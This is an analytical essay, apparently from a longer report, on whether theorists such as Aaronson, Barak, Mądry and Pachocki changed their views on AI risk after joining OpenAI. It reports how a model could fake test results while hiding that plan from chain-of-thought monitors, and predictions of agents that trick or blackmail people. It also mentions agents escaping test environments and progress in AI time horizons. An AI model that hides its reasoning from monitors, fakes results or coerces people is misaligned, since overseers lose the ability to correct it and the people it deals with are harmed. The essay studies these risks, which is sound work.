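Aaronson and Barak are old friends who joined the same company, so their changes of view may not be typical. A good test would compare perhaps a dozen other theorists who wrote about AI risk before and after joining a lab with another dozen who wrote over the same years without joining one, but the public record contains far fewer.

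### Aleksander Mądry's three statements

Aleksander Mądry comes closest to being a third case. He is an MIT professor who became known for fast algorithms for network flows and later studied why machine learning systems fail. In 2023 he gave members of the US Congress three written statements within nine months, one before he joined OpenAI and two afterwards.

In March, while still at MIT, Mądry told a House subcommittee that tools like ChatGPT were "simply pattern extractors" and that people should not think of them as human. His *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023) lists unreliable answers, bias, scams and fake images among the risks, which it calls real but "manageable". In one unreliable answer, ChatGPT gave a pound of feathers the same weight as two pounds of gold, probably because the classic riddle appeared so often in its training data. Mądry also worried that so few companies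 could afford to train the largest models that whole industries would depend on a handful of them. If one of those models had a hidden bias against graduates of a particular school, every hiring tool built on it might share that bias. He did not discuss AI systems escaping human control.

By June 13, Mądry had started a leave at OpenAI. In a footnote to his second *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023), for a Senate subcommittee, he said he was speaking only for himself. He mentioned existential risk in the first paragraph, as something other people had already discussed, then set it aside to focus on persuasion. He described how a chatbot might befriend someone online, talk mostly about sports and films, and occasionally slip in a political message. With enough such bots, one person could run a campaign that once needed thousands of volunteers. He proposed labels on AI-made content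 and watermarks, which Aaronson was then developing at OpenAI. He also suggested a rule borrowed from money-laundering law, under which AI companies would identify their clients and report suspicious activity.

In December, speaking for OpenAI, he described his new team in the *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023). The team studied catastrophic risks and said it would begin with four: personalised persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and "model autonomy". He wanted to replace hypothetical scenarios with measurements and to set thresholds at which OpenAI would change how it developed or released a model.

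Mądry's public list of dangers therefore grew between March and December, from biased and unreliable tools to possible catastrophes. But his June statement shows that persuasion already worried him, so the company's list partly continued his own concerns. Model autonomy is the item closest to loss of control, but he raised it only as the head of a team whose job was to track it, which doesn't necessarily mean he had come to think it was worse than other dangers. His silence about loss of control in March is also weak evidence of what he believed, because he was answering a broad question about whether the country was ready for AI.

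A later statement from Mądry himself would help show whether his views changed. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI moved him to a job related to AI reasoning in 2024, about a year after he told the Senate that AI "merely mimics reasoning". According to AIChief, he has since announced that he is leaving to start a venture on the economic effects of AI.

### Arrivals with half a record

Sébastien Bubeck, who wrote a book on the theory of convex optimisation, spent a decade at Microsoft Research before joining OpenAI, according to the Computer History Museum's *Sébastien Bubeck*. He is best known for a 2023 paper that found "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, which he also discussed on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023). This work is about what the model could do, and how capable someone thinks a model is doesn't determine how dangerous they think it is. It therefore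 gives no baseline for Bubeck's view of AI takeover, so he can't serve as another case. A fuller comparison would also examine Adam Kalai, a learning theorist who also moved from Microsoft to OpenAI.

Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced at a press conference that he was going to OpenAI to work on safety. According to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*, he had co-written a paper in 2025 about "omnicidal" futures, in which AI kills most or all of humanity. He considers AI safety the most important question of our time and thinks a lab is the best place to work on it. Ten days after the award, he told the podcast TOE that he was leaving academia only temporarily but was still grieving.

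Tsimerman's 2025 paper is a good baseline because he published it well before he announced his move to OpenAI. He has worked there too briefly for anyone to say whether it has changed his mind.

Some mathematicians have changed their minds about AI's abilities rather than its risks. Ken Ono, another number theorist, told Physics Today that he was very sceptical about AI's value for research when he went to a meeting in Berkeley in May 2025, where participants were to assemble 50 research-level problems for testing AI models. He found that one of OpenAI's models had a remarkable command of the fields he knew best. That may well have affected how soon he expects very capable AI, but it isn't evidence of whether he expects such AI to turn on people.

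Many theorists who join labs in the future may have made no earlier statement about AI risk. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a September 2026 post, says that "droves of academics" were considering jobs at frontier labs without having heard the basic arguments that AI might destroy humanity. This is the impression of one person, who wants to talk those academics out of going. If it is right, most of them have never formed a view to compare with a later one.

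### A warning from OpenAI's chief scientist

Jakub Pachocki trained as a theorist and joined OpenAI around 2017, soon after finishing a doctorate in optimisation at Carnegie Mellon. He later became chief scientist. He was never an established theorist outside the labs, so his career doesn't offer a before-and-after comparison. But his essay *An Alien Mind* (September 6, 2026) shows what a very senior person at OpenAI was willing to say in public. In it, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

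Pachocki begins his argument with how engineers make a large model. They repeat a simple adjustment an enormous number of times instead of designing the model's behaviour piece by piece, and the result is too complicated for anyone to describe fully. He called large training runs experiments that sometimes surprise the people who run them. He added that an AI only has to beat people at enough things, not everything, to become very dangerous.

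Pachocki distinguished goal alignment from value alignment. An AI has goal alignment if it tries to do the task someone gives it. It has value alignment if it follows broad principles even when its instructions conflict or its situation is unlike any in its training. He thinks value alignment matters more in the long run, and he sees a weakness in each of the main ways to produce it.

One way to train a model to behave well is to reward it for following a written set of principles. This often works well, but how well depends on how many kinds of situation the training covers. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents refrained from manipulating people but did other things that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them. The other way is to steer a model towards the well-behaved parts of the text it first learned from. If the company then trains it hard on very difficult tasks, the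 model can learn to distort its good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever gets the task done.

Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model will behave in new situations, so Pachocki thinks testing the results may matter even more than the training methods. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while it works. Suppose a model writes that it can't pass a test honestly and will fake the result. If trainers penalise it for writing this, it can improve its score by leaving the sentence out and still faking the result. It has no such incentive to hide its plan if trainers judge only the finished work. OpenAI has therefore tried not to train on the reasoning. It hid the reasoning from users of its first reasoning model mainly to avoid pressure to clean it up.

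Pachocki reported that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and companies have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down. He hopes that better training, and monitors that read a network's internal activity, will help. Even so, he expects doubts about monitoring to increasingly slow AI progress.

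Barak, Pachocki's colleague, had written eight weeks earlier. In 2025 Barak wanted an AI that complied with a specification rather than one that loved humanity, while Pachocki wants both integrity and "love for humanity". Barak also wanted AI to use reasonable judgement where the rules run out, which narrows the disagreement. They disagree more about hidden goals. Barak argued that current models fail in ways that stay close to their tasks, while Pachocki predicted that some agents will pursue their own objectives and will bargain with, trick or blackmail people to get help. Both could be right, since Barak was describing the models of 2026 and warned that the pattern might not last.

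Pachocki strongly expects that progress could continue until AI drives its own development. He said OpenAI is directing its research towards this because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but he denied that speeding up is the right choice for the field as a whole. The best argument he sees for training much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them to secure computers, stop rogue agents and invent new protections. He added that this argument must not become an excuse for recklessness.

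He proposed minimum safety standards that developers would have to meet before continuing, with outside auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce them. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common in the meantime, and said OpenAI would hold back on its own if necessary. He also wants governments to make international coordination a top priority. He goes further than Barak, who in July wanted a verified pause to be available as an option.

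The essay has a serious gap because Pachocki didn't say how much confidence in monitoring would be enough, or what test result would make OpenAI stop. And if labs have to build self-improving AI to stay at the frontier, they will all build it. He asks for rules that bind everyone because of this problem, but in the meantime his company is heading towards the outcome he warns about. Readers can believe his warning is sincere and still judge OpenAI by whether it slows down.

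Pachocki traced his alarm to internal research results from mid-2023. He was recalling this later, so an earlier essay by him would be better evidence of when his views changed.

### Theorists without a lab post

Ben Edelman should be the ideal comparison for Barak, because they signed the same essay in November 2022, and then Barak went to OpenAI while Edelman went to work for the US government. NIST, the federal standards agency, lists him as Agent Security Lead at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on his staff page, *Benjamin Edelman (Fed)* (2024). His team studies how attackers can manipulate AI systems and promotes secure ways to build and use them, according to TechCongress' *Ben Edelman*.

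This work fits the essay's preference for computer security, but it doesn't show whether Edelman still doubts takeover, which neither biography mentions. Even if he had written a sequel, he would be an imperfect comparison, because the 2022 essay leaned towards Barak's opinions and Edelman was much earlier in his career. Government employees also have to be careful about what they say in public.

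Michael Nielsen is a better comparison. Like Aaronson, he is known for his work on quantum computing, and he now works at the Astera Institute, a private research organisation. In 2023 he set aside a few weeks to decide what he thought about the danger from superintelligence, but it took him several months. His *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) describes what he called persuasion paradoxes, which make it hard to offer strong evidence for or against the danger. He thought that without such evidence, people often fall back on their prior beliefs, their own interests and the opinions of their group.

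In April 2025, Nielsen took a firmer line on which danger matters most. In *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), he argued that the fundamental problem was how much raw power superintelligence would provide, including the power to build dangerous technologies more easily, rather than whether a rogue AI escapes control. He thought many people wrongly dismiss the whole danger because they find rogue AI implausible. He also argued that much alignment research, however well meant, speeds up progress towards catastrophic abilities.

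*Which Future?*, a talk Nielsen published in February 2026, begins with an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15 (Nielsen, 2026). The fallout killed people and caused serious radiation exposure in more than a thousand others. The example suits his argument because the harm came from experts misjudging what they had built, not from a bomb with its own goals or a terrorist who had stolen it.

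Nielsen writes most about which danger ranks first and which remedies work, two of the five questions that make up a view on AI risk. It is hard to tell how far he moved on either, because he already discussed an "alignment dilemma" in his 2023 notes and said in 2025 that his point about power was not new. He may have sharpened an old opinion rather than changed it.

Neither Nielsen nor Barak worries most about a rogue AI. Barak expects well-equipped defenders to keep dangerous inventions in check, while Nielsen fears the inventions themselves and thinks successful alignment could even make matters worse. People outside the labs can therefore play down takeover too, and doing so doesn't necessarily make them feel safer.

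For the mathematician Terence Tao, only later views are available for comparison. In 2023 he joined Pachocki and Sutskever on a panel that OpenAI hosted for an audience that included many mathematicians. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) uses "existential risks" to mean risks to the livelihoods of skilled people whom AI appears to replace. Coda Story similarly quotes a doctoral student who called language models an existential threat to the mathematical community. Someone who only counted uses of these phrases would mistake fears about a profession for fears about human survival.

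Christiano had already left OpenAI when he put the chance of AI takeover at 10 to 20 percent in the 2022 debate with Barak and Edelman. He moved into AI safety too early to count as an established theorist who later joined a lab, but his dated statements are unusually clear. In May 2023, Fortune (2023) reported his view that civilisation could be at risk if it became unable to function without AI. By September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control in the very near term. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) contrasted this with his longstanding belief that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people could make it safe.

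Christiano's statements suggest that he now expects the danger sooner. They don't show that he considers takeover more likely overall, because he already saw a meaningful risk in 2022. He published the warning as he was taking a role at OpenAI's nonprofit, so it is weaker evidence than an earlier text would be.

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who works outside the labs, is not a theorist in the sense used here, but his views have moved in the opposite direction. He had warned that superintelligent systems might deceive people and try to preserve themselves. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" in a year because his research pointed to a technical solution. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop that solution, so he has a stake in its success even though he doesn't work at a lab.

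### Few people and one company

Everyone described here who took a lab post went to OpenAI. These cases can't show whether OpenAI attracts unusual people or affects them in unusual ways, because they include nobody from Anthropic or Google DeepMind for comparison.

The timing also makes it risky to compare only Pachocki's views in 2022 and 2026, because a reader might credit his job with a change that was happening to people everywhere. Pachocki's warning appeared on September 6, 2026, Semafor reported Christiano's on September 10, and on September 15 Aaronson wrote that the Singularity had begun. Pachocki worked at OpenAI, Christiano was taking up a role at its nonprofit, and Aaronson had left OpenAI two years earlier. All three had just lived through the same summer of AI-written proofs and escaped agents.

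The sample is also tiny. It includes three theorists with statements from before and after they joined a lab, if we generously count Mądry, and one outsider, Nielsen, with statements from roughly the same years. Even the most lopsided result possible, in which all three insiders clearly changed their minds and Nielsen clearly did not, could be due to chance. If one of the four was going to keep the same views regardless of lab work, there would be a 1 in 4 chance that it was Nielsen.

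People with strong views also write more. If 20 out of 100 theorists came to fear an AI takeover, and half of those 20 wrote about it but only one in twenty of the others did, readers would find ten alarmed theorists and four calm ones, and might conclude that most of the field is alarmed. A theorist's job also affects what they publish. Aaronson, Barak and Mądry all worked on safety at OpenAI, where writing about danger was part of the work. A theorist who joins to make models better at mathematics has less reason to write about takeover.

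Requiring two dated texts makes the record more reliable, but it misses a common kind of change. People who go from never thinking about AI risk to worrying about it constantly usually wrote nothing about it earlier. Aaronson is a rare exception because of his 2008 post.

There are too few cases to estimate how much working at a lab typically changes a theorist's views. But Pachocki's essay shows that lab employment doesn't always keep theorists from warning about loss of control. Tsimerman was writing about human extinction before he went to OpenAI, so a theorist can become that worried without working inside a lab.

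## The case that evidence changed their minds

The simplest explanation for the theorists' later views is that they were responding to improvements in AI. In April 2023, Aaronson told Filan that GPT could solve high-school word problems but still struggled with college mathematics. Aaronson later reported on his blog that Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. After that much progress, it would be harder to explain why a theorist's forecasts hadn't changed than why they had.

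People who make this argument often fail to distinguish public progress, which everyone saw, from *insider exposure*, which means evidence or experience that a person gets only by working inside a lab. Private evidence should change insiders' views before outsiders' views, whereas public evidence should change both at the same time. Suppose a lab makes a discovery and keeps it secret for a year, and anyone who knows about it should expect very capable AI ten years sooner. A theorist at the lab will cut ten years from her forecast at once. An equally sensible outsider will do the same a year later, when the lab releases a product, and the two will agree again. The insiders' early changes should mostly concern technical questions, because a person can learn from an unreleased model how fast AI is improving but not whether Congress will pass a good law.

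### The fourteen months before o1

Pachocki said that in mid-2023, an OpenAI research project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced him the company could scale up reasoning models. These language models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. He said he and a colleague spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people and wondering how to alert everyone else.

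Everyone else had to wait until OpenAI (2024) described its first public reasoning models, the o1 series, in a safety document dated September 12. If "mid-2023" means the start of July, insiders had a head start of a little over 14 months.

The results undercut an argument Barak made publicly in 2023, while he was still an outsider. He thought reinforcement learning added too little to a model's abilities to make it chase a reward by any available means. OpenAI later trained o1 with what it called "large-scale reinforcement learning". Barak's reasoning was sensible given what outsiders knew, but one of his premises soon stopped being true.

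At least three theorists worked at OpenAI during those 14 months. Aaronson was there for nearly all of that time and left shortly before the release. Mądry had arrived by mid-June 2023. Barak's official start date was January 2024, so he could have known about the results roughly eight months before the public did. But working at a lab doesn't guarantee access to its results. Aaronson was a temporary contractor who worked mostly from Texas, and a company may tell few of its staff about its best idea.

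If the secret results changed these men's minds, what they wrote or said in those months should show it. Barak posted nothing on LessWrong during that time. Mądry's testimony of December 2023 added catastrophic risks to his earlier list, but he was speaking for OpenAI. The best evidence comes from Aaronson. In May 2024, a reader of his blog asked whether his time at OpenAI had changed his mind about the importance of AI safety. Aaronson replied that he didn't know whether his overall view had changed in those two years. He said his "one monster update" had followed GPT's success.

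That answer counts against the idea that insider exposure changed Aaronson's view. Confidentiality might have stopped him from explaining a change, but he could still have said that his view had changed. But the reader had asked about the importance of safety, and Aaronson could have given the same answer even if he had come to expect powerful AI much sooner.

In January 2025, four months after the release of o1, Barak forecast that AI would reach "AGI level" within two to four years. Any outsider could have tried o1 by then and reached the same conclusion, so the forecast is not good evidence that he had learned something privately. It would have been if he had published it in the spring of 2024, before o1 was released.

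### What working inside taught them

Insiders may learn less from seeing secret results than from taking part in the research. In a LessWrong comment, Barak compared working at a lab to "on policy" reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions rather than from records of behaviour that may have come from another system. Barak thought that even someone who could read all of a lab's internal information would learn less from it than from running experiments or questioning the people who had run them.

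Suppose a report states that a model cheats on 10 percent of programming tests. A reader may wonder whether it would cheat less if the instructions allowed it to give up, but the report contains only one number. A researcher at the lab can change the instructions and find out by the evening. If cheating drops to 1 percent, she can try to make the improvement permanent by changing how the lab trains the model. After a few hundred rounds of this, she will have an intuition for how models behave that she would struggle to write down.

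Because companies sell access to their models, outsiders can also run the first of these experiments, but they usually can't retrain the strongest models. Barak's argument therefore works best for questions about training and monitoring, the area where he introduced his most important new idea, bounded misalignment. He based it partly on AI companies regularly using one copy of a model to monitor another and finding that this works. Few outsiders could have watched that happen every day, so this is the best candidate for something a theorist learned by working at a lab.

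Barak also seems to have shifted slightly on what alignment requires. In January 2025, he wanted AI to comply with a written specification and to use general moral principles only to fill gaps. By the summer of 2026, he was writing that he was not an "intent alignment absolutist" and that models need good values both to interpret their instructions and to handle situations nobody foresaw. He was working on this technical question at OpenAI when his emphasis changed. But the reason he gave was that no set of instructions can cover every case, an argument that someone outside the lab could have made in 2025.

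Most of what Aaronson says he learned is about people and companies. His watermark worked as he had proved it would, and tests confirmed that nobody could tell the marked text from GPT's ordinary output. Getting OpenAI to use it was harder, and he was still trying in May 2024. By then he had come to see watermarking as a test of whether AI companies could agree on a popular safety measure that might put any one of them at a disadvantage.

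Aaronson drew another lesson from November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and the company took him back within days. He concluded that AI development would never slow down just because safety researchers had "bad vibes". Slowing it would take dramatic evidence, either from real life or from a controlled experiment, so he now gave more weight to research that tests models for dangerous abilities. He had a closer view of Altman's firing and return than most people, but both were widely reported. The conclusion also strengthened an opinion he already held, since he had told Filan seven months earlier that a measurable trend towards danger could justify a halt.

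Aaronson also reported that in two years he had never found a "smoke-filled room" where OpenAI's leaders laughed at people who took safety seriously. Several readers replied that such a group would be unlikely to invite him, and he agreed that he couldn't rule it out. His conversations with people who had quit are better evidence. He knew most of them, and he said their view of the leaders' motives was probably closer to his own than to his critics'.

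### From one hour to 27

The best-known public measure of AI progress is relevant to what Barak and Edelman doubted in 2022. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) at METR proposed the "50 percent time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI completes with a 50 percent success rate. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models.

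As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and a computer can score the results. METR usually averages the times of the people who succeeded at a task. Each AI then attempts the task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance that an AI completes a task that takes a person time $t$ is

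$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the AI's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ sets how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If $\beta$ is 1, the AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

An AI with a two-hour horizon is typically several times faster than people on the tasks it completes, so it may work for less than two hours. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and of the tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. By a thousand-hour task, METR has in mind something like repairing a complicated program in which each fix exposes another fault, rather than a thousand separate one-hour problems.

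In March 2025, the best horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours. They used newer, harder tasks because METR's older set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) had found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that pace, a one-hour horizon would have grown to only about seven hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues put the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months.

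The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

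Equal multiples don't always represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The growth since March 2025 started at about an hour, above that easier range.

These figures matter because Barak and Edelman had argued that AI would succeed at long tasks too rarely to learn them well. In a rough model where an AI has the same chance of a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work, that chance is 50 percent for an AI with a one-hour horizon and about 2.5 percent for one with a 27-hour horizon. Someone who doubted in 2022 that training could produce AIs capable of long projects had good reason to reconsider by 2026, whether or not they worked at a lab.

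Barak and Edelman's other doubt was about strategies that nobody can judge for years, and METR's measure provides little evidence about it. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would pass 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work, in a little under three years. But METR couldn't finish timing people on ten-year tasks by then, and a computer can't score a company's strategy the way it scores a program.

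AI does noticeably worse where success depends on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

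Insiders may therefore have reasons to be less impressed than outsiders. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons projected from METR's benchmark with OpenAI's data on its own staff's work. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured. A theorist who sees models fail at ordinary research tasks every day could reasonably expect slower progress than someone who sees only METR's chart.

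### Who moved first

Public evidence explains Aaronson's changes of view well. The largest came before he joined OpenAI, when GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 impressed him, and after he left, when AI agents broke out of their test environments and AI solved famous mathematical problems.

Barak had changed his mind by early 2026 about whether AI was speeding up its own development, which is the clearest sign that people inside the labs had a head start on the evidence. Many outsiders got comparable evidence only on November 5, 2026, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared. METR had seen internal data and estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, mostly because of AI.

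Outside forecasters reacted to METR's report within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had been forecasting when a company would rather keep the AIs doing its research than a team of the world's best human researchers. Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest of the group, had given it a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. Five days after the report, everyone in the group thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised. He now thought full automation of that research soon was much more likely, but an "intelligence explosion" afterwards only moderately more likely, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold back progress.

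These reactions are good evidence that what insiders see can change a reasonable person's mind, since it changed the minds of people who didn't work at Anthropic. Barak changed his view before the outsiders did, but he moved towards one that some of them already held, because Kokotajlo's team had described such a speed-up in *AI 2027*.

Barak also came to worry more about small groups gaining power, and he took a possible pause more seriously. Experiments on unreleased models can't explain much of either change, as we would expect if working inside a lab mainly changes views on technical questions. He may have learned from public events instead.

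### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Theorists can say that evidence they saw inside a lab changed their minds without showing it to anyone, which makes this explanation hard to check. Even METR, which had unusual access, reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the most informative evidence, on the ground that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could at least tell readers which of its findings depended on the redacted material, but lab employees usually don't do this in their blog posts. Pachocki, for instance, strongly expects progress to continue until AI improves itself, and he bases this on "internal results" that he doesn't describe.

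But secrecy often only delays outsiders' chance to check a claim. Someone who dismissed a warning about reasoning models in the summer of 2023 could have tried such a model 14 months later. Pachocki didn't publish his account until 2026, so it was a recollection rather than a forecast that could have proved wrong. An insider who wants outsiders to believe him could publish a dated prediction and keep the method secret. Barak accepts a similar standard. He thinks safety researchers at OpenAI have more influence than it appears from outside, but he doesn't expect outsiders to take the staff's word for it and hopes to persuade them "with deeds rather than words".

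Studying today's models may also teach researchers little about much stronger ones. Aaronson answered this objection in 2023 by comparing AI safety to the P versus NP problem. He told Filan that researchers have solved many problems that any route to the answer would require them to solve, though nobody can tell how much work is left. He thought that making language models safer was progress of the same kind. If there is a continuous path from GPT to an AI that could end civilisation, some of what works on GPT should carry over, and he suggested that there may be less to worry about if no such path exists.

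The last step is weak because a sudden jump in ability would make today's lessons less useful without making the stronger AI any less dangerous, as Aaronson accepted elsewhere in the interview. Pachocki reported that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly thanks to work that OpenAI had pursued for a long time, so lessons from weaker models do carry over to some extent. But he also warned that progress in alignment might not keep ahead of progress in intelligence. Evidence from current models is a good reason to revise claims about those models or about the speed of progress, but a much weaker reason for confidence about a superintelligence. Barak mostly respected that limit when he warned that misalignment might not stay bounded.

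Finally, people with the same access disagree. METR found that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. At OpenAI, Barak emphasised in July 2026 that current models rarely pursue hidden goals. Eight weeks later, Pachocki predicted agents that would trick and blackmail people.

People can learn from the same evidence and still disagree. Suppose two researchers see an experimental result that is four times as likely if AI will soon improve itself as it is if AI won't. One who began with a 5 percent chance of self-improvement should move to about 17 percent, and one who began at 50 percent should move to 80. Both have learned the same amount, but they are now further apart. Shared evidence can therefore explain why two people changed their views without explaining where they ended up.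 Without an earlier essay by Pachocki to compare with his warning, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's results pushed him and Barak in opposite directions or whether the two men started far apart.

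## The case that labs drew theorists who already held these views

If Barak and Pachocki started far apart, OpenAI may not have changed either of them much. A *selection effect* is a pattern caused by who joins a lab, whom it hires and who stays, rather than by anyone changing their mind. Barak's doubts about AI takeover fit this explanation well. He set them out in November 2022, and in 2026 he still thought AI was more likely to go badly through many smaller failures than through a takeover. Someone who first read him in 2026 might attribute this view to his job at OpenAI, but he had argued much of it as a Harvard professor.

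### An invented field of theorists

Suppose that of every 100 theorists, 20 are alarmed about AI, 50 are moderate and 30 are dismissive. Moderates join labs far more often than the other two groups. The alarmed rarely join because they don't want to help build something they fear, and the dismissive rarely join because they see no safety problem to work on.

| View | Share of the field | Chance of joining a lab | Recruits per 1,000 theorists | Share of recruits |
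|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 20% | 2% | 4 | 7% |
| Moderate | 50% | 10% | 50 | 88% |
| Dismissive | 30% | 1% | 3 | 5% |

In the example, moderates make up half of the field but about 88 percent of the recruits. Someone comparing the recruits with everyone else might attribute the difference to working at the lab, even though nobody changed their mind.

The effect of selection depends on how likely theorists with different views are to join a lab, which varies with the job. An alignment team wants people who take the danger seriously. If 10 percent of alarmed theorists joined, they would make up 27 percent of the recruits, more than their share of the field. Selection can therefore leave a lab with theorists who are calmer or more worried than others in the field, so whether it explains their views depends on how the lab recruited them.

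### How Aaronson and Barak came to OpenAI

OpenAI found Aaronson through his blog. Several readers had asked him what it would take to get him to work on alignment. Aaronson treated this as an amusing hypothetical and replied that money mattered less than having a technical question, "even just a small one", that he could hope to answer and had an unusual angle on. He said he had a terrible record of working on things out of obligation. Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious.

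Aaronson told Filan that he was "very skeptical at first". He accepted OpenAI's offer because he had come to think progress in alignment was possible and because he expected an exciting year for AI. He wrote that he wouldn't have got involved if OpenAI's staff hadn't impressed him by discussing the subject in detail and with open minds.

A theorist with different views might have dropped out at each step of Aaronson's recruitment to OpenAI. One who never wrote about AI would not have had readers asking about alignment or received a message from Leike. One who thought alignment was hopeless would not have found a small question worth spending a year on, and one who thought OpenAI's concern for safety was a pretence would have declined the job. Aaronson's condition for taking the job was already close to the "Reform" outlook he described five months later, in which researchers learn by working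 on problems they can test now.

OpenAI also let Aaronson keep his own way of working, so he had one less reason to change his opinions. When a reader suggested that AI was a field for young people, Aaronson, who was 41, answered that he would be doing complexity theory in a new domain, much as he had done all his career.

Barak's route is less well documented. His CV does not record who approached him or what doubts he had, but it shows that he was moving towards AI safety while still at Harvard. It lists a 2023 National Science Foundation grant, shared with Sitan Chen and Sham Kakade, for a project called "A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term". The title covers both near-term and long-term worries, which Aaronson had placed on one continuum. Barak had also spoken at OpenAI's alignment workshop that February, so the company knew of his interest in safety before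 he joined.

OpenAI does not seem to have required the theorists it hired to agree with its existing projects. In November 2023, while Aaronson was trying to get the company to use his watermark, Barak and his co-authors published a paper on why strong watermarking of language models is impossible. Aaronson said the attacks it described were consistent with ones he already knew about, but still worth spelling out formally. OpenAI was willing to employ both, so if it selected for opinions at all, it probably did so loosely.

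### Who stayed

Selection continues after people join a lab, because some of them leave. In June 2022, Aaronson said he would be working with Leike, Sutskever and John Schulman at OpenAI. All three had left by late August 2024. Fortune (2024) listed seven other researchers who had left, and quoted Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo, who had defended much of the Orthodox view against Aaronson, had quit in April. The Superalignment team, which Leike and Sutskever led and to which Aaronson belonged, was breaking up, and its members were moving to other teams.

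Departures like these can make a company's staff seem to have become less worried even if no one has changed their mind. For example, if a safety team of 20 alarmed members and 20 moderates loses half of the alarmed members and a fifth of the moderates, 10 alarmed members and 16 moderates remain. The alarmed share falls from 50 to 38 percent.

Barak arrived in January 2024 and stayed through all of this. Because he kept his Harvard chair, he could have left more easily than most of his colleagues, so his decision to stay is some evidence that he was comfortable there. Aaronson's departure is much weaker evidence, since his leave was due to end that summer anyway. The people on Fortune's list may not all have left because of disagreements about safety.

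OpenAI has also brought in people who were more worried. In September 2026 it appointed Christiano, who had led alignment research there from 2017 to 2021, to the board of its foundation. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), he joined a committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, that oversees safety practices at the for-profit company. His appointment counters the idea that OpenAI invites only people who play down loss of control, although a company may want different qualities in an overseer than in an employee. Tsimerman is a better counterexample because he was joining the staff, and he had written about human extinction before he announced the move.

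People who leave a lab can also stay in touch with those who remain. Barak writes on his blog that Kokotajlo and Schulman both gave guest lectures in his Harvard course in the fall of 2026.

The last stage of selection depends on whose writing gets noticed. Outsiders know what Aaronson and Barak think because both were keen bloggers long before they joined labs. A theorist at OpenAI who holds different views but has no blog would not appear in this comparison.

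### What each man had already published

If selection explains a theorist's later position, an earlier version of it should appear in something he published before the job.

| Later position | Earlier version | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, November 2022: people who misuse AI are at least as worrying as a hostile AI | 2008: he feared what people would do to civilisation more than what machines would do | Partial, since he was not yet discussing AI as a weapon |
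| Aaronson, November 2022: safety researchers should test ideas on existing systems | June 2022: he wanted to compare theories with real models | Close, but he had already accepted the job |
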